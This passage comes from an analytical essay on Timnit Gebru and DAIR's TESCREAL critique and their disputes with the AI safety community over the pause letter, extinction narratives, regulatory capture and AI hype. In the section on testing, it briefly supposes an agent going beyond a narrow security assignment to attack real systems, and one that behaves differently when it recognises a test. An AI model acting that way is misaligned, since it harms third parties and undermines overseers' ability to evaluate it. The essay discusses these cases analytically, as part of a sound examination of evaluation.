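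Ozy Brennan, a critic of the term, accepts part of this. Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk, lists assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to shape it, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats, and thinks the label can help outsiders follow the conversation. In Brennan's view, the mistake is to assume that everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, makes the related criticism that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it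 is.

"Milieu" would be a better word than "movement", because members of a movement usually work towards a common end and these two camps lobby for opposite policies. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky on the most important policy question than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen, so whether someone belongs to the bundle is a poor guide to what they want governments to do.

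Some left-wing transhumanists reject the label. In June 2023, before the paper appeared, James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They accused critics of combining philosophies that partly contradict one another into an invented reactionary plot by Silicon Valley elites. They called for a left-wing futurism that would repair the flaws in these ideas, and were still arguing against the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Calling the paper a conspiracy theory is unfair, because it relies on public grants, published books and known affiliations, and its argument does not require secret coordination. But Hughes and Sennesh are evidence that a commitment to transhumanism does not determine a person's politics.

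### A dispute about facts or about values?

Brennan's essay mostly answers Torres's popular writing, such as *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* in Truthdig, because Torres has written far more on the subject than Gebru. It does not address the history of eugenics or the argument about testing. It mainly argues against Torres's fear that people who expect paradise will justify any means of reaching it.

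According to Brennan, effective altruists enjoy repugnant thought experiments, as moral philosophers generally do, but rarely act on them. Their large funders split their money between people alive today and future generations. Brennan says the real disagreement is factual: whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

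A person can have reason to put AI ahead of climate change without counting future people. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, which corresponds to eight million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive. For someone who gives AI a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone, the figure is 80 million.

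When the probabilities become minute, the disagreement is mainly about values. Brennan says that no significant number of people devote themselves to AI because of a one-in-a-billion chance. Gebru remembers hearing almost exactly that reasoning, more than ten years before the 2023 conversation, from someone who had attended an effective altruism conference. One anecdote cannot show how common the reasoning was, but it explains why she associates the movement with it. Brennan also undercuts the claim that the disagreement is about facts by concluding that it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. It involves both facts and values, since better forecasts could settle how urgent AI risk is but not whether a universe full of digital minds would be worth having.

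Gebru and Torres also call the bundle a secular religion, with AGI as either saviour or destroyer. Scholars of religion have taken up the comparison. *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in The Immanent Frame, cites Torres while examining the repeated "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto. Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world. The comparison describes the movement's tone, but it doesn't show that the movement's predictions are wrong.

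### Ideology and money in the race for AGI

The evidence about the companies' founding is strong. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for Goertzel's book and then co-founded DeepMind in 2010. His co-founder Demis Hassabis approached the investor Peter Thiel after the Singularity Summit, and Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn all invested. Thiel had also given more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist donor and later a convicted fraudster.

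Others now have ordinary financial reasons to continue what these people started, even if they don't believe in the singularity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023, over 300 times the Open Philanthropy grant. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes an agreement between the two companies that defines AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

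Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may not know about them, but maintain that the ideologies "drive the AGI race". Torres's reference entry makes the more defensible claim that the race "emerged out of" the movement. Showing that ideology drives the race today would require showing that the companies would behave differently if they cared only about profit. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the account highly polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, which doesn't answer the second criticism.

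### Do the old prejudices persist?

The paper's examples are damning for the people involved. In messages to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Several prominent people in the bundle have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and IQ. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest, as an existential risk. Existential risks are threats of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

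The most telling example is PELTIV, short for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", a system for scoring people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, because only IQs above 120 earned them. Work on AI scored highest, and work on poverty or climate scored low.

Gebru and Torres go further and describe such attitudes as widespread, but a collection of the worst statements cannot establish that. Showing it would require a survey, or at least a sample of the movement's writing not chosen for its offensiveness. Most of these examples also come from activists and philosophers, not from the engineers who build AI systems.

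The harm can also be explained without assuming prejudice. "Stochastic Parrots", an earlier paper Gebru co-wrote, had already traced it to a simpler cause, the huge, skewed and undocumented collections of web text that companies use to train models. A firm with no interest in eugenics would get much the same result from the same data.

### Can anyone test a system with no defined task?

Engineers normally test a system against a specification of what it must do, under which conditions and how reliably. AGI has no agreed specification. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own worries and feelings, and no single test could cover both.

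The paper's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise research, solve maths problems and do many other tasks. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta took the public demo down after three days. By contrast, the facial recognition software in Gebru's earlier work performed a single task, so researchers could count its errors and compare them between groups.

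General models can still be tested. Developers, governments and independent groups regularly evaluate them by measuring particular abilities or dangers. A hospital that wants a general model to summarise patient records can test it on patient records. But no evaluator can certify a model for every use that someone may later find for it. Though this is a weaker claim than saying that general models are untestable, it is enough to put the burden of proof on a company that sells one model for everything.

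The case for caution is stronger with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a company asks an agent to probe the security of a practice network and mistakenly leaves the agent connected to the internet. The assignment is narrow, but an agent with general skills could go on to attack real systems. Testing how well it does the assigned job would not reveal that danger. This is close to the problem Gebru and Torres warn about.

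Evaluators could test for such behaviour by giving an agent chances to overstep its assignment and counting how often it does. A low count would be only partly reassuring, because an agent that can recognise a test might behave differently in real use. A more specialised agent with the same internet access might also do damage, so generality would not be the only cause of an accident like this. "Inherently unsafe" therefore overstates the case, because the danger also depends on what people connect a system to and how closely they watch it.

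A defined task doesn't guarantee safety either. Amazon's Mentor app only scores drivers, and it still penalised one for avoiding a collision, though its narrow task made the error easy to recognise. Well-scoped systems also have a drawback, since much of the appeal of a general model is that nobody has to foresee every task. Gebru and Torres see a drawback to general models too, citing Lesan's chief technology officer, who reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete.

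Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion without relying on the argument about eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), whose co-authors include Gebru's former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder to say which research goals are worthwhile and who should choose them. It cites Gebru and Torres as one of several challenges to the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI, but its own argument starts from researchers' inability to agree on what AGI is.

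## Where do DAIR and the AI safety community disagree, and what does the evidence say?

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders and campaigners who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. Many have ties to effective altruism, and many distrust the companies racing to build AGI, as DAIR does. But the two sides clashed in March 2023, when an open letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support its call for a pause on large AI models.

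### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, and liability for harm caused by AI. Its 31,810 signatories include Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

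The letter's first sentence warns of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" and cites "Stochastic Parrots" first among its supporting research. The paper's four listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, replied through DAIR on March 31. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's better proposals. They agreed with several of these, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that citing people implies only that they endorse that particular sentence. That is a poor defence, because the sentence describes AI in the terms they reject.

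The four Stochastic Parrots authors had their own list of dangers, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, none of which a pause would achieve. The four authors denied that AI development is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and wanted the public to have a say in what companies build.

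Mitchell also raised a practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gave no way to measure this. She added that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, of whom Musk was one of the largest. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting it, and the institute acknowledges in its FAQ that AI's harms include discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. Both sides therefore agreed that present harms exist, but disagreed about whether talking about extinction makes them harder to address.

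### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* argues that the real threat is harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, rather than the imagined end of humanity. Bender told Congress that people who overlook how much of the meaning in a machine's output they supply themselves can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios" instead of real harms.

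*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

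The table shows how reading headlines about extinction changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-value measures how likely a change at least this large would be if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
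| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe and, in Study 1, of immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur. Study 3's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true change there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a drop as large as Study 2's. People in every group in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate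 harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the result and treats it as more credible because Hoes was unsympathetic to the safety community. She had announced the study with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

The distraction argument looks weak as a claim about what the public worries about. But Hoes and Gilardi tested responses to five headlines within minutes, which is weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage or what people will campaign for. More importantly, they did not measure funding or lawmakers' time. Both are limited, so extinction risk could draw grants and hearings away from present harms even if people worry about both. Testing this would require tracking grants, bills and hearings before and after the 2023 surge in extinction coverage, and comparing them with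 those for other technology issues.

There is some evidence that officials spent time on the risk of extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risks, notes that extinction came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This does not show that the officials would otherwise have discussed the pay of content moderators. If they did spend less time on present harms as a result, safety researchers can still reply that a catastrophe on that scale deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

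Campaigners have a different reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, but that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. If they are right, the safety community would gain support by taking up some of DAIR's subjects.

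### Who benefits from the warnings?

DAIR's second charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape to their own advantage the rules meant to restrain them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among those at the White House announcement.

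Two days later, Gebru criticized the deal in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She argued that the executives market faulty and unreliable products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent", then lobby to police themselves even though existing law could hold them liable. She thinks a company whose product injures people should be held responsible like any other manufacturer, however intelligent it says the product is.

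Even a sympathetic reader of the agreement describes it much as Gebru does. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step and a path towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies decide the scope of their own oversight. Gebru is right about this agreement, although the companies benefit more from the absence of binding rules than from the capture of existing ones.

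Gebru's account of the executives' motives is less convincing. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that they had played up the danger because they wanted stock market listings and defence contracts. She then said that they were using the same danger as an excuse not to list. Her explanation fits both decisions, so neither can test it. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and said he answered that only AI could kill every human. Musk was therefore making this argument long before ChatGPT was available to sell. He may well have believed it, though people can sincerely fear AI and still write rules that serve their own interests.

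The safety community's best reply to the charge that its warnings are marketing for AI companies is that much of what it asks for would hurt those companies. The pause letter would have stopped their most important projects. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, the industry's main goal, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed.

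Amodei is a harder case because he is both a company's chief executive and a prominent voice on AI risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed binding American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous training. Labs might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan would not leave labs to police themselves, but *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture" too. Sacks is on the opposite political side from Gebru. People can therefore make the same accusation to defend companies from new rules or to demand that courts enforce existing ones.

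The content of a rule is a better guide to its effects than who proposes it. A power to block training would bind Anthropic along with everyone else if officials the company didn't choose exercised it. The effect of a uniform waiting period is less clear, because it slows the leading firms but may also preserve their lead. Compliance costs could keep out small competitors unless the law applies only to the largest models. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it, which avoids Sacks's conclusion without giving the companies control.

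Gebru's preferred remedy, liability, also has limits, because it works best when someone has already suffered harm and can trace it to a company. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models responsible were still in development. A victim might sue for negligence afterwards, but MacCarthy and Beier want legal standards for the experiments themselves. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency to avoid "regulatory debt", the problems that build up when governments stretch laws written for other industries. Courts can enforce existing law while legislators write new rules, so Gebru's demand is compatible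 with these proposals.

### Are the systems oversold?

DAIR's third charge is that companies and safety campaigners both exaggerate what AI can do. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term that lumps together very different kinds of automation, so poor products benefit from the reputation of good ones. They say employers use the promise of automation to cut staff or make jobs worse, even where the machine is a bad substitute. In their view, predictions of doom also help sell AI by making it seem powerful. The book recommends asking what a system automates, who benefits and how it was tested.

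The two also critique examples of hype on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which had 32,000 downloads by December 2023, according to DAIR. Gebru's own book, *Deep Unlearning* (2027), is not out yet. Her American publisher lists it for February 16, 2027, and Verso's British edition follows on March 2. Verso describes the book as part autobiography and part manifesto. When Gebru discussed its themes on Democracy Now! (*Deep Unlearning*, 2026), she stressed the training data, saying that even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

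The results of late 2026 contradict part of this case. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45% came with code that lets a computer check the proof. In the same month, another OpenAI proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that this proof had also passed a check in Lean.

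Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, however well the proof is written. Bender argues that language models seem intelligent because human readers supply the meaning, but a proof checker supplies no meaning. One can still dispute whether the model understands mathematics, but it clearly does more than produce text that looks like mathematics to a trusting reader. Anyone who dismissed talk of powerful AI as hype because readers supply the meaning underestimated the technology.

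A capable model can still be unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), estimates that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. That is extraordinary for unsolved problems, and the failures do little harm because mathematicians can discard them, though OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. An asylum seeker who relies on a machine translation from Tigrinya has no comparable way to check it, and may learn of an error only when an official rejects the claim. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. DAIR's warnings about unreliable systems apply mainly to open-ended tasks.

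Last summer's cyberattacks complicate both sides' arguments. MacCarthy and Beier blame badly designed experiments, which supports DAIR's insistence that companies, not machines, are responsible. But a system that can break into a real company's computers is more than hype, and its unreliability made it more dangerous. The attacks don't show that AI will cause human extinction, but they do show that a system can be both faulty and powerful, contrary to what Gebru's contrast between the two implies.

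Impressive abilities also don't guarantee useful products or a fair return on investment. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on the AI build-out. DAIR maintains that a language's speakers should profit most from technology built on it. A proof about 3-SAT has no bearing on that claim, or on whether data labelers earn a decent wage.

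### Common ground

Both sides want people outside the companies to test AI. The pause letter asked for a system of audits and certificates, and Amodei's plan includes outside tests. People can also work out how to measure bias without agreeing about AGI. DAIR's Dylan Baker and OpenAI's Lama Ahmad both contributed to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), a guide to assessing bias and other effects of systems that generate text, images, audio and video.

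They also both want companies to document what they build, though they don't always want the same things documented. DAIR cares most about where training data comes from and who labelled it. It reports that leading research conferences had begun to require documentation for datasets by 2023. Amodei's risk assessments would focus on dangerous abilities. A regulator could require both kinds of documentation, and an auditor investigating a failure would probably need them.

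The pause letter's demand for "liability for AI-caused harm" is close to what Gebru asked for in 2026. The disagreement is about what should happen before any harm occurs. Gebru wants courts to apply the law to the products companies sell now, while much of the safety community also wants governments to be able to stop a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

Some people from the two sides have already cooperated. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms in 2023. When the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared the statement, she quoted a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study that called for urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future hazards.

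Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) suggests that the research is less divided than the debate. Their review of mostly peer-reviewed work found a large body of safety research on practical problems in current systems, including adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output). They warn that equating AI safety with extinction risk could put off people who care about safety for other reasons. But the safety community that DAIR criticises publishes much of its work on forums and company websites, which a review of journals and conferences would largely miss. Research on current systems also doesn't necessarily address the harms that concern DAIR, since an engineer can make a content filter harder to fool without examining what the moderators who labelled its training data were paid.
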